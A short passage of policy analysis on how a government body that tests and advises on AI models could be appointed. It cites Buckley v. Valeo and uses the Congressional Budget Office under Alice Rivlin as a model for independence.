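Both parties would need to trust the first members before the body had a record. Congress can't let its own leaders choose people with power over companies. It tried this with some of the first members of the Federal Election Commission, and in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court held that this violated the Appointments Clause. The president would have to nominate the body's leaders, although Senate leaders from both parties can agree on names and refuse to confirm anyone else.

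Congress has more freedom to choose the body's head if the body only tests models and advises. Congressional leaders have chosen the director of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, since 1975. The House and Senate initially wanted different candidates and took months to settle on the economist Alice Rivlin. Her office questioned President Carter's energy plan and later President Reagan's budget forecasts, which annoyed both parties and helped establish its independence. An AI evaluator would find it harder to earn trust this way, because outsiders can compare a budget forecast with what happened but may never see the evidence behind a decision about a dangerous model.
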